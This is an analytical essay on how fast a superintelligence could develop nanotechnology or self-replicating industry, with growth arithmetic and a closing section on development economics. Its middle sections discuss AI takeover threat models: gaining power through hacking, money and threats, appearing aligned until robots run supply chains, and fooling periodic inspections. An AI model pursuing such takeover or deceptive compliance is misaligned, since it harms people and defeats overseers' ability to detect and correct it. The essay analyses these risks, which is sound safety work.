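Mechanosynthesis has an advantage here because nothing has to grow. The bonds between carbon and silicon form almost instantly, and an AI could speed up most of the microscope work involved. It would have more trouble speeding up the synthesis of new kinds of tool molecule, which takes several steps, some of them slow.

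### Parallel trials

Some chains of experiments are long only because people try one approach at a time. Suppose each approach has an independent one-in-four chance of working. Trying them one after another takes four rounds on average, while trying 16 at once gives a 99% chance that at least one works in the first round. The AI would run four times as many experiments and finish in about a quarter of the time.

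Trying many approaches at once requires the AI to think of them in advance, which it can't always do. For example, nobody can measure how a diamondoid bearing wears until someone has made one. Amodei believes that many of the most important discoveries in biology, perhaps the majority, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Drexler's route to nanotechnology leaves less room for parallel work, because each generation of machines has to build the next.

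### What automated laboratories have achieved

Robots have already made some experiments much faster. At Berkeley's A-Lab, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays, while an AI agent interprets each result and proposes the next test. Sisson (2026) reports in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* that the laboratory completes these cycles about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

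A hundredfold speed-up would cut the eight years of experiments in the earlier example to about a month, but it may not fully apply to them. Part of the gain comes from running the lab around the clock, which gives it 168 hours a week, about four times a person's working week. Robots can also handle many samples at once. Neither shortens the time a powder needs to bake, so a long chain of tests that each depend on the last would gain less than a large batch of separate ones.

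Reliability also matters more in a chain of experiments, because one wrong reading spoils every later result that depends on it. If each round has a 2% chance of an error that nobody notices, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is about 13%. Equipment failures cause delays as well. When a rack jams or a sample spills at the A-Lab, the work stops, and a graduate student may have to log in remotely to fix it. The laboratory's best-known paper, from 2023, reported making dozens of new materials in days. The journal later corrected it, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

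Other projects have made different parts of the work faster or cheaper:

- OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes connecting the GPT-5 model to an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Together they cut the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40%. The same budget then buys two-thirds more protein, which allows more trials per round but doesn't make a round shorter.
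- Laboratories usually need weeks or months to get their instruments working together. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) presents a shared specification that cuts this to hours or minutes. AI agents can then run microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel, and sometimes recover from hardware errors without help. This saves the most time in projects that keep changing their equipment, as nanotechnology research would.
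- NVIDIA's ENPIRE software lets physical robots run their own cycle of trying something, testing it and revising it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, calls the cycle crude, but also a taste of how a superintelligence might try to use robots to act in the physical world.

Together, these results suggest that a tenfold cut in ordinary laboratory work is realistic, even with AI well short of superintelligence. But none of them involves mechanosynthesis or building a new kind of scientific instrument.

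### Building better instruments

Better instruments shorten every later experiment that uses them, so a superintelligence in a hurry would probably develop them first. Amodei estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or measurement technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in biology. He believes that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, partly because some came much later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

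CBN's inverted microscope may be another late discovery, since a superintelligence might have thought of swapping the tip and the surface decades earlier. But CBN's first results came more than six years after its funding, which suggests that having the idea was only part of the work.

Instruments also limit what an AI can learn from each round of experiments. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, points out that the best method for studying a white blood cell measures 20,000 variables but kills the cell, so it captures only one moment of a changing process. Current instruments can be fast, keep the cell alive or measure many variables, but none does all three. CBN's researchers have a similar problem, because they see the surface only before and after a reaction.

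How quickly the instruments themselves improve depends on what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time, the time it takes to go once around a feedback loop. For AIs that design better AIs, the paper finds that accelerating growth would probably end when the generation time can't shrink any further. The same reasoning applies to tools that build better tools. Suppose nanotechnology takes 20 generations of equipment and the first takes a year. If every generation takes a year, they take 20 years in total. If each takes half as long as the one before, they take about two years. If the times halve but can't fall below a month, they take a little over three years, and 16 of the 20 generations take the minimum of one month.

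MIRI's example of the Human Genome Project is better evidence about how much instruments can improve than about how quickly a sequence of dependent steps can be finished. The two years the project saved understate the improvement in instruments, because the planners had already counted on sequencing getting cheaper. The decades since are better evidence of it, as the cost of sequencing has fallen by several orders of magnitude, which Amodei mentions. But reading a genome is easy to divide up, because different machines can read different fragments at the same time and a computer can fit the pieces together afterwards. A project in which each machine has to build the next can't be divided up this way.

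### Scarce equipment

Even experiments that could all run at once need equipment to run on. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs the factory-automation company Arda, made this argument in a podcast interview in November 2026. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the interview, describes the reasoning he rejects, which is that progress would double in speed if AI automated 50% of AI researchers' work, and would be ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Amdahl's law gives the same figures if the automated work takes no time. McGrew objects that they cover only the researchers' labour. When he led research at OpenAI in 2024, he says, the company was short of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that train AI) and the networks connecting them, not engineers.

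McGrew estimates that AI researchers now get about 35% of the discoveries they could from their GPUs, and that fully automated research might raise this to 90%. That would be a one-time increase of about 2.6 times, and going from 90% to 99% would add only another 10%. He expects progress to rise sharply and then level off until someone builds more hardware. Even an AI that could design a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun) would need existing bulldozers to clear the ground for a factory to make more of them.

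The argument is sound for a fixed set of methods, but 100% is only the best anyone could do with those methods. An AI that invented a more efficient kind of experiment could get more from the same equipment than McGrew's limit allows. It would also start with all the existing bulldozers, laboratories and chip factories, if it could get access to them. McGrew himself expects that once robots have spread through the physical world, machines will design and build new factories, so he mainly disputes how quickly this will happen.

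His factory examples give some idea of how long construction takes. A carmaker takes about two years and $200 million to build a plant. A conventional automated line takes half a year to build, and becomes useless if the shape of a part changes. Factories that rely on people can adopt a new design in about seven days, and Arda hopes to do the same with robots. Its software has already cut one engineer's time to simulate a part's assembly from several days to 90 minutes. Planning time has fallen much faster than construction time, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

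geohot is the pen name of George Hotz, whose company sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. He describes suppliers who send the wrong part, components that fail after 20 minutes and chips that warp in the oven. These problems are manageable, he writes, but people's slowness usually isn't the cause of the delay. A ship from China takes three weeks whoever is waiting for it. His chip example is a little less rigid than he suggests, since some of the three months goes on waiting in line for busy machines. A superintelligence with its own factory could send its chips to the front of the line, but each chip would still have to go through hundreds of steps in order.

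### A sample estimate

Epoch AI's three steps can be used to make a rough timetable. The technology in this example is a machine that makes moving diamondoid parts, including the tips of its own tools. Such a machine falls far short of a nanofactory, but nobody could build a nanofactory without it. The example assumes that the AI's thinking takes no time, that its owner lets it use a hundred microscopes like CBN's, that it employs chemists and engineers, and that the necessary reactions exist. The tasks below come from the list of what laboratories still lack, and the numbers are invented to show the method.

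| Task | Rounds in sequence | Days per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make new tool molecules | 15 | 30 | 450 days |
| Find reactions that build in three dimensions | 100 | 2 | 200 days |
| Detach the parts and get them moving | 30 | 5 | 150 days |
| Build instruments with many probes | 4 | 180 | 720 days |

Doing all this one task after another would take 1,520 days, or a little over four years. But engineers could build the instruments while the chemists and microscope operators did the other three tasks, which take 800 days in total. The programme would then last about 2.2 years.

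Next, suppose robots make tool molecules ten times as fast. That saves 405 days of chemistry but brings the finish forward by only 80 days, because building the instruments still takes 720 days and is now the limiting step. An estimate that applies one average speed-up to the whole programme would miss this.

The number of rounds is the weakest part of the estimate. The 2.2 years would become 6.6 if every count is three times too low, or about nine months if every count is three times too high. The assumption that a complete set of reactions exists needs its own probability. Someone who gives that a 50% chance, and gives the AI a 60% chance of finishing within five years if it's true, should give a 30% chance of success within five years.

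Protein machines would probably arrive sooner than diamondoid ones, because laboratories can already make new proteins to order. At three days a round, 40 rounds of testing would take four months. MIRI's milder claim, that testing wouldn't have to take very long, is therefore quite plausible for protein machines. Whether it holds for diamondoid machines depends on how quickly an AI could improve the instruments.

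### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could bring about a century of technological progress in just a few years. It lists nanotechnology among the dangerous technologies that might result. Under Amdahl's law, with the 60–40 split used earlier, a century of progress in a decade requires experiments and construction to go four times as fast, and a century in three years requires them to go about 13 times as fast.

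A fourfold speedup seems achievable for work that robots can do, given the A-Lab's record, but it would be much harder for clinical trials that follow patients for years. An average across all technologies is also a poor guide to any one of them. Epoch AI similarly argues that even a correct forecast of economic growth can't be used to predict when a particular invention would appear.

The same calculation works for Cotra's forecast. If people would need 20 years, eight of them for experiments and construction, then finishing in one or two years means doing that part four to eight times faster. If people would need 60 years, 24 of them for experiments and construction, it means doing that part 12 to 24 times faster. These speed-ups are large but not absurd, and they don't require the AI to get everything right the first time. However, they have to apply even to the slowest tasks, such as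 building new instruments, where there is the least evidence of any speed-up so far. One or two years is possible for diamondoid machinery, but only if the chemistry works and nearly every stage goes well.

The forecast also depends on what equipment exists when the research begins. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that some technologies might not advance faster until AIs and robots have started to expand industry, because researchers would lack the physical infrastructure for their experiments. If nanotechnology is one of these, a superintelligence would control a large and growing industry before it had a nanofactory.

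## Whether a misaligned AI would need nanotechnology at all

Lacking a technology doesn't limit an AI much if it can do the same work another way. MIRI accepts this about nanotechnology. After its long case for molecular machines in If Anyone Builds It, it adds that its guess about them "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book". In the takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. MIRI still expects a superintelligence to find some technology at least as powerful as nanotechnology, but thinks humanity would lose even if it didn't.

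Given this concession, proving that diamondoid machinery is impossible would refute MIRI's view of how an AI would probably win, but not the book's main claim. MIRI still needs evidence that other routes would work, which the concession doesn't provide. Any other route has to give the AI power over people and keep the AI's computers supplied with electricity and spare parts once people stop helping.

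### Computers, money and people

A misaligned AI could gain a lot of power using only what already exists. It could earn or steal money, break into computers, and hire, persuade or threaten people to do physical work. *For FAI*, written by a materials scientist, describes this kind of takeover as far more convincing than one by nanoassembler. Parts of it no longer sound hypothetical. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) mentions that the US government briefly restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, days after its release, because the model was so good at hacking.

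Dictators have taken over whole countries without inventing new technology. They made alliances inside an existing government and broke them when convenient, while other people ran the railways and fed the army. But a dictator needs subjects who keep working, and so would an AI that ruled this way. An AI could therefore take power using computers, money and people, but these would not let it do without human workers.

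They could help with the second job indirectly. An AI that controlled enough people, or had earned their trust, could get them to build the machines that would replace them. The AI would still need a new industrial base, but this route would give it time and resources to build one.

### If Drexler is wrong

A 2025 LessWrong post, *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, argues that a superintelligence could replace human industry even if molecular nanotechnology never works. The post's author, who admits to knowing little physics, gives up one assumption at a time:

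1. Drexler's exact designs may fail. But biology has tried only a small part of what is possible, so something similar might still work.
2. Perhaps biology is already about as good as molecular machinery can get. Even so, people consist of that machinery and can build power stations and chip factories, so an engineered organism might too.
3. Perhaps nobody can engineer life to that degree. Robots in ordinary factories could still build more robots and more factories.

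This is better than a plain list of technologies that might work, because the last fallback needs much less new science than the first. But the last fallback is also much slower, so the title is right only if speed doesn't matter.

The second step is the most speculative. The post imagines a social species, a little like ants, with an inborn ability to build a nuclear power plant. Storing the plans wouldn't be a problem, since a gram of DNA can hold about 215 petabytes. A commenter on Forethought's study of industrial growth proposed a different version, based on fruit flies, which can double their total weight every one to three days. If 1,000 engineered flies of a milligram each doubled their total weight every two days, they would weigh a billion tonnes after 100 days. They would then merge, through something like metamorphosis, into 10 billion biological robots weighing 100 kg each.

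The arithmetic is correct, but the flies would need an enormous amount of food. The last doubling adds half a billion tonnes of flies in two days, and their dry weight alone is more than ten times the weight of the grain that the world's farms grow in that time. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had more basic doubts. Metamorphosis rebuilds a single animal and doesn't merge millions of them. Larger and more capable animals also reproduce more slowly (rats take about six weeks to double), and it isn't clear how flies would take instructions from an AI.

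Computer chips are another problem because there is no obvious way to grow them, although brains show that living tissue can compute. Engineered biology might well supply an AI with materials that cells can already make, but there is much less reason to think it could replace all of industry.

### A machine shop that copies itself

The third step relies on factories that can copy themselves without human labour. Carl Feynman (2024), in *It’s time for a self-reproducing machine*, designed a small one called the Autofac. It is a metal shed about a metre across and weighs 50 kg. It contains a two-armed robot 30 cm tall and a set of miniature machine tools, all controlled by an AI in a distant data centre. Given a 60 kg package of steel castings, electronics and other parts, it would build another Autofac in about five weeks.

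Feynman starts from the time a skilled machinist would need to build a copy of a machine shop, which he puts at about a year. A professional machinist he asked agreed. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size and so work five times as fast. The robot never sleeps, which makes it four times as fast again, but it is clumsier than a person, so he doubles the time:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

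In a comment on *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, a post in Binder's technical series, Feynman notes that the factories' small size gave him his largest single gain. Without it, the answer would be six months. He suggests letting the tiny factories multiply first and building larger ones only at the end.

The first year is also uncertain. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* guessed that replicating the contents of a machine shop would take about five years, even without electronics and a few other difficult parts. If that is the right starting figure, Feynman's formula gives six months even with miniature tools.

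### An economy without workers

Binder starts instead with the whole US economy. Government tables record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. Binder imagines replacing all the workers with robots and computers and reinvesting all output, then calculates how fast the economy could grow. With 2017 production methods and no new inventions, output would double about once a year. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

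Economies grow far more slowly today because more machines are of little use without more workers to run them. An economy that can build robots to do the work doesn't have this problem. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. According to *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, the economy would double in just over two years.

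The next step is to choose production methods that suit cheap labour. Over the past 70 years, American factories have replaced workers with expensive machinery. If robot labour costs almost nothing, a steel mill from 1947 that employs more workers but needs less equipment can be the better choice. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* combines several such changes and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Feynman's estimate without miniaturisation falls in the same range.

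Forethought estimated the doubling time using two rougher methods. US factories produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one year with better management and round-the-clock work. Comparing the cost of a humanoid robot with the value of its work also gives about a year, after allowing for new factories. Forethought describes its report as a rough research note. Its estimates agree fairly well with Binder's, but both rely on data about today's factories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

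All these estimates assume that AI can already do the work of every person in the supply chain. Vasco Grilo made a fair comment when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast episode with Binder. He thought Binder's analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little information about how likely it is.

### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Energy is one of the slowest parts of the economy to expand, so Binder worked out his fast-doubling solar power system. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* describes the panels as a thin plastic film stapled to the ground, weighing about 100 grams per square metre. They would last one year instead of the usual 25. A long-lasting panel is a poor investment when the system doubles every few weeks, because most of its life would come after it had become a tiny part of the total.

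With batteries for the night and 1,000 km of transmission lines, the system would take about 10.4 days to generate the energy needed to make it. If energy were the only cost, it could grow at a rate of 1/10.4 per day and double in

ln 2 × 10.4 ≈ 7.2 days.

Adding the energy used to build the factories raises this to 13 days, and construction and processing delays raise it to 16. Across four versions of the design, with generous allowances for transport delays, doubling takes between ten days and a month.

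This doesn't mean the rest of the economy could double in weeks. In Binder's model of existing industry, free energy would cut the shortest possible doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then be the limit. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much, but is less sure about robots and chips, which have longer supply chains.

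### Forty doublings

Everything people have made and still use, most of it concrete, gravel and brick, weighs roughly a trillion tonnes. Growing from one tonne to a trillion takes 40 doublings, because 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, and growing from a million tonnes takes 20.

| Doubling time | Basis | From one tonne | From a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | MIRI's figure for Drexler-style replicators | 40 hours | 20 hours |
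| 2 days | Fruit flies | 80 days | 40 days |
| 16 days | Binder's solar system | 21 months | 10 months |
| 5 weeks | Feynman's Autofac | 3.8 years | 1.9 years |
| 6 months | Existing and older factory methods | 20 years | 10 years |
| 1 year | 2017 factory methods | 40 years | 20 years |

The last row looks reassuringly slow, but an AI that used ordinary industry wouldn't have to start with one tonne. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models an automated sector that reinvests all its own output and also receives investment from the rest of the economy. If investment I arrives at a steady rate and the sector's own growth rate is λ, its capital after t years is

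K(t) = (I/λ)(e^(λt) − 1).

Suppose the world invests 1% of its output in the sector each year, and the sector's capital doubles yearly (λ = 0.69). After eight years the sector would have capital worth about 3.7 years of world output, roughly as much as all the capital that exists today. At the same doubling rate, reaching that amount would take 40 years without investment from the rest of the economy.

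Growth might also speed up. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as manufacturers gain experience. If the first doubling from one tonne took a year, and the doubling time never fell below two weeks, 40 doublings would take between three and ten years. They would take a little under seven years if the growth rate doubled after every three doublings.

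Growth could be slower at first than in these calculations, because few of today's factories make robots or the tools to build them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Starting with today's economy, an AI would therefore probably need several years to build an industrial base that could run without people, even if everyone helped.

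### Where growth would stop

Growth can't keep the same doubling time forever, and the table's last few doublings need the most resources. An Autofac draws 3 kilowatts, so a trillion tonnes of Autofacs would use about 60,000 terawatts. Binder estimates that solar panels on all the world's land would provide about 6,000 terawatts, enough for 100 billion tonnes of Autofacs. Energy would run short after about 36 doublings. The total weight of what the Autofacs had built could still grow, though, because buildings and roads don't draw power.

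Materials run short at about the same stage. Autofacs are mostly steel, and a trillion tonnes of them would need three and a half times the iron in known ore deposits. They could extract iron from ordinary rock, but that takes more energy. Some rarer elements would run out much earlier. *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that the solar design would use up current reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, five or six times the energy people use today. Seawater contains more iodine, and other panel designs could probably do without caesium. Tin would run short at around 1,000 terawatts, and copper once panels covered most of the land.

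Heat is the limit that matters most to living things. Nearly all the energy a machine uses ends up as heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so adding 1% to the heat the planet must radiate raises its absolute temperature by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.7°C. Extra water vapour in the air would then add to the warming. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so fusion or fission plants would reach that 1% at 1,200 terawatts, about six doublings from present energy use. Solar panels add much less heat because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. A misaligned AI might not stop at this limit, since machines can work at temperatures that would kill people and crops.

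Physics also rules out the table's 40 hours for nanotechnology that runs on sunlight. Making a kilogram of solid carbon from carbon dioxide takes at least 33 megajoules. In the final hour the machines would have to make half a trillion tonnes of it, using 23 times as much power as all the sunlight that hits the Earth. If they covered the planet and used a quarter of the sunlight's energy to make carbon, a trillion tonnes would take nearly eight days. Getting the carbon from plants would take less energy, but there aren't enough plants to change the conclusion.

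Hourly doubling is easier to defend for microscopic machines while they are still scarce. At 25% efficiency, a diamond film a thousandth of a millimetre thick could collect enough energy to copy itself from about 40 minutes of average sunlight. A film a millimetre thick would need 27 days. This is one reason small machines can multiply faster than large ones. But they would lose some of this advantage if they had to run an economy. Binder points out that nanotechnology can't avoid the energy that batteries and transmission lines require, so a system that needed them would still take weeks to double. A system that did everything locally might double its energy supply in several days.

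### Parts the factory can't make

The most serious objection to self-replicating factories is that they don't make all of their own parts. Carl Feynman acknowledges this about the Autofac, the self-replicating factory he describes. Each new one needs a "starter pack" of about a kilogram, which includes the electronics, wire and grinding materials. In his scenario, one Autofac on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic becomes a thousand after a year, and they start building windmills and a steel mill. Two years later there are a billion, after people have delivered a billion starter packs.

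The packs' weight understates how hard they are to make, because a kilogram of electronics takes far more work than a kilogram of steel. In the final five weeks, the Autofacs would need half a billion packs, or about 14 million a day, which is roughly four times the rate at which the world makes smartphones. Once the supply of bought-in parts limits growth, the factories can multiply only as fast as the industry that makes those parts. If that industry doubles every two years, the number of Autofacs will too.

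A superintelligence could use simpler parts. Controlling a lathe doesn't take the latest chips, and an AI that could accept low output could make chips with electron beams that draw each pattern directly. This is too slow for most commercial production, but the machines are simpler than those in leading chip factories, and an AI with plenty of robots could build many of them. Binder's main reply, in the comments on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, is that chipmaking is a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so the economy could build far more of it. A commenter there still thought chips could easily become the bottleneck after a few doublings. Binder hadn't investigated this in detail, and it remains one of the weakest points in the case for rapid growth.

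Long supply chains also cause delays. If a factory's own growth rate would be a, but every new machine has to wait a time τ before it starts work, the actual rate λ satisfies

λ = a × e^(−λτ).

A three-month wait would lengthen the Autofac's doubling time from five weeks to about 11. Forty doublings would then take more than eight years instead of four. Faster tools wouldn't help much then, and the AI would do better to shorten the wait by putting its suppliers close together.

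Economists often make a broader version of this objection. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" in production would limit any explosion in growth. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of workers. By then AI would probably have learned the last task. Binder's answer works for jobs that people can learn quickly, but not if the weak link is a scarce machine that takes two years to build.

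### Depending on human industry

Until it has its own supply chain, an AI needs people to maintain power stations, mine metals and make chips. If it killed these people or badly disrupted their work, the electricity grid could fail within days or weeks. Most of the AI's computers would then stop, and so would the factories that make replacements. An AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason to keep human industry running.

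The usual reply is that a small part of the AI could survive a collapse. A chip connected to a solar panel and batteries doesn't need the grid. The AI could use a pair of remote-controlled robots to collect more chips and panels from abandoned buildings, then run more copies of itself on them. Solar panels can last for decades. If the AI collected a million chips and 5% failed each year, about half would still work after 13 years. It could spend that time learning to make simple replacements.

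This shows that an AI might recover eventually, but it assumes that no organised group of people is left to stop the AI and that the AI can run on a few scattered chips. An AI that needed a large data centre would lose much of its ability when the grid failed, just when it had to rebuild industry. Most AIs would probably find it safer to wait until robots ran the supply chain.

A misaligned AI that still needed people would have good reason to appear helpful. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* expects that if the easiest way to replace people is to build a complete robotic supply chain, alignment will appear to succeed on the first try. The AI would explain the benefits of robotic factories to investors and governments, and people would find out what it wanted only after the factories could run without them. Good behaviour during this period would therefore be weak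 evidence of good goals, because an AI with bad goals would behave the same way.

### What nanotechnology would change

Nanotechnology would make an AI's takeover much faster. Even allowing for the limits on sunlight, Drexler-style replicators could grow from one tonne to a trillion tonnes in a little over a week, compared with nearly four years for the Autofac and longer for ordinary factories. These times exclude developing the first working machine, which would probably take much longer for a nanofactory than for a robot factory. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and Will MacAskill, puts nanotechnology last of three stages of industrial growth: AI-directed human workers, then autonomous replicators, then atomically precise manufacturing.

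Secrecy would also be much easier with nanotechnology. MIRI imagines replicators too small to see spreading through the air, whereas a million tonnes of Autofacs would be 20 million sheds using 60 gigawatts, well above Britain's average electricity use. Nobody could hide that many sheds, but the AI might not need to if people believed the factories were working for them.

Nanotechnology would mainly change how long the AI depended on people. Replicators that ran on sunlight and air wouldn't need miners, chip factories or a grid, so the AI could do without human help almost at once. If it used ordinary factories instead, people would keep some power over it until machines they didn't control could make every essential part. During those years, people could withhold parts, cut off electricity or refuse to build the next factory.

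A slower takeover would also give people more chances to notice that something was wrong. Suppose inspectors check the AI every three months, and each check has an independent one-in-five chance of exposing a hostile plan. Over four years, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of the 16 checks exposes it. A takeover lasting a week or two would probably fall between checks. But if the AI could fool every inspection in the same way, the checks wouldn't be independent, and all 16 together might be little more likely to expose the plan than the first one alone.

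The same LessWrong commenter thought that if an AI was only slightly smarter than people and had nothing better than robot factories, people might get two or three attempts at alignment, but only if they were willing to shut down factories that were making their owners very rich. Binder doubts that every country would do this, because any country that kept its robots running would soon be much richer than those that stopped.

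## Whether missing know-how is what keeps today's world from being a utopia

The utopia claim is that people lack only the knowledge of how to build nanotechnology. A fair test is to ask, for each of today's harms, whether know-how alone would remove it if everyone's money, laws and motives stayed the same. Preventing deaths from measles, dementia and artillery fire doesn't require the same thing in each case.

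### The city water system

Fukuyama heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that artificial general intelligence would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. He answers that engineers already know what a good municipal water system looks like, and that the obstacles are political and social. Residents don't want to pay more for water, union members at the water authority don't want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets torn up. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who gets in their way. Fukuyama thinks a superintelligent machine might understand these problems but would have no way to overcome them.

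His diagnosis is convincing, since one more design for a waterworks wouldn't change any of these people's minds. But he treats all the obstacles as fixed, when know-how could remove or reduce some of them. A cheap way to lay pipes without digging would satisfy the business owners, and a cheaper system would help with the bills and the budget, though neither would get rid of the gangs.

Fukuyama's argument about natural resources is weaker. He writes that the planet can't sustain 8 billion people at an American standard of living, but that depends on the methods people use. The average American uses energy at a rate of about 9 kilowatts, so 8 billion people living that way would use about 75 terawatts. That is a little over 1% of what Binder thinks solar panels on all the world's land could provide. Building and running such a system cheaply is partly a problem of know-how.

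### How economists look for the limit

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) gave economists a method for settling arguments like this. A struggling country usually has dozens of problems, and its government can fix only a few at a time. The paper recommends starting with the constraint whose easing would do the most good, and it provides a tree of questions for finding it. The first question is whether investment is low because projects would earn too little, because investors couldn't keep what they earned, or because loans cost too much. If projects would earn too little, the next question is whether the cause is bad roads, unskilled workers or poor access to technology.

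Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows why a shortage isn't always what holds an economy back. In the 1990s both countries saved little, and their workers had some of the fewest years of schooling in Latin America. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate was over 30% after inflation, and the country was borrowing heavily abroad, so people clearly wanted more capital than they could get. El Salvador, by contrast, had some of the lowest lending rates in the region, and its banks had more money than local borrowers wanted. When Salvadorans abroad began sending much more money home, investment hardly changed. Extra schooling also raised earnings far more in Brazil than in El Salvador. More saving would probably have helped Brazil, while El Salvador mainly lacked projects worth investing in.

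The main limit can also change over time. The Dominican Republic grew quickly for more than a decade after fairly modest reforms, until a banking crisis in 2002. Hausmann and colleagues suggest that growth had made the country's weak institutions a greater hindrance, until they became the main limit on further growth.

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, developed the method further. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, uses four tests from their work, which MCC's *Constraints Analysis* lists. Something is probably a binding constraint if:

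1. it is expensive;
2. investment or growth changes when its supply changes;
3. people take on costs or risks to get around the shortage, as when a factory buys its own generator because the power grid is unreliable;
4. businesses that depend on it do badly, while those that can do without it thrive, just as camels thrive in a desert and hippos don't.

MCC also gives the results for 30 country programmes. Governance, which includes regulation, the rule of law and political stability, was a binding constraint in 20 of them, transport in 16, energy in 14, education in 10 and innovation in only two.

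These results favour Fukuyama, but they can't settle the utopia claim. MCC's *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis* explain that analysts compare each country with similar ones. No country lags behind its neighbours in nanotechnology or in curing old age, so this comparison would never identify either as a constraint. The tests are also about private investment, and prices understate what poor people need, because a mother who can't pay for her child's malaria treatment adds nothing to its price, however much she wants it.

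### Two meanings of know-how

The economist Ricardo Hausmann believes that poor countries do lack know-how. In the World Economic Forum's *So what is technology?* (2014), he asks why they stay poor when anyone can ship a machine or post a manual online. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *Why Nations Fail* that ruling elites keep out technology that might threaten their control. Hausmann agrees that this has often happened, but he notes that governments that want shared growth, such as South Africa's after apartheid, also often fail to achieve it.

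Hausmann thinks the missing part of technology is know-how, the ability to perform a task, which can take years of practice to acquire. The tennis champion Rafael Nadal can return a serve but couldn't explain how in a way that would improve anyone else's game. Many abilities also belong to groups. For example, no letter carrier can run a postal service alone. Hausmann compares a country to a quartet, which can find a missing bassist but can't become a philharmonic orchestra in one step because it lacks too many players. Know-how therefore spreads slowly, mostly when skilled people move somewhere new and train others.

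Hausmann points out in *Knowledge moves when people do* (2013) that emerging markets are much less productive today than rich countries were in 1960, even though the rich countries had less schooling and older technology then. Santos and Hani report in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, yet income gaps between countries widened. Part of the reason is that many schools taught very little. In six of ten developing countries, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school couldn't read a few sentences without help. All this fits Hausmann's account, although bad government could explain much of it too.

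Fukuyama uses "knowledge" to mean the design of a water system, while Hausmann uses it to mean the practical skill to run one. A city can have excellent blueprints but nobody who can find leaks, maintain the pumps and collect the bills. Fukuyama says such a city lacks an implementation plan, and part of that plan would be know-how in Hausmann's sense.

Hausmann and Fukuyama disagree mainly about what would happen if a skilled team arrived from abroad. Hausmann would expect it to do well. He notes that foreign investors who bring know-how to Chile and China earn more than the 4 to 5% that those countries get on their savings abroad (Hausmann 2014). Fukuyama would expect politics to stop the team, as it sometimes does. In Cochabamba, Bolivia, a foreign-led consortium took over the water system in 1999 and raised prices. The government cancelled the contract the next year after mass protests.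 Depending on the city, the limit can be a shortage of skill or a lack of consent.

Hausmann's account gives little support to the utopia claim, because it concerns know-how that many engineers already have, such as how to run a waterworks, whereas nobody knows how to build a nanofactory. But it does suggest that AI could help poor countries more than Fukuyama expects. Hausmann (2018) contrasts a human translator with Google Translate, which makes some of the translator's skill available anywhere. An AI that could talk a repair crew through each job might spread practical skills much faster than engineers can by moving from city to city.

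### Remedies that don't reach people

For most harms, looking at people who already have money, peace and a competent government helps show whether know-how is missing. The necessary know-how probably exists if these people have escaped the harm, and may be missing if they haven't.

Nearly everyone in rich countries has safe water. Worldwide, 2.1 billion people lack it, including 106 million who drink untreated water from sources such as rivers and lakes, according to UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025). The customers of Fukuyama's armed resellers pay extortionate prices for water that engineers have long known how to supply cheaply, which meets the first and third tests for a shortage of water systems.

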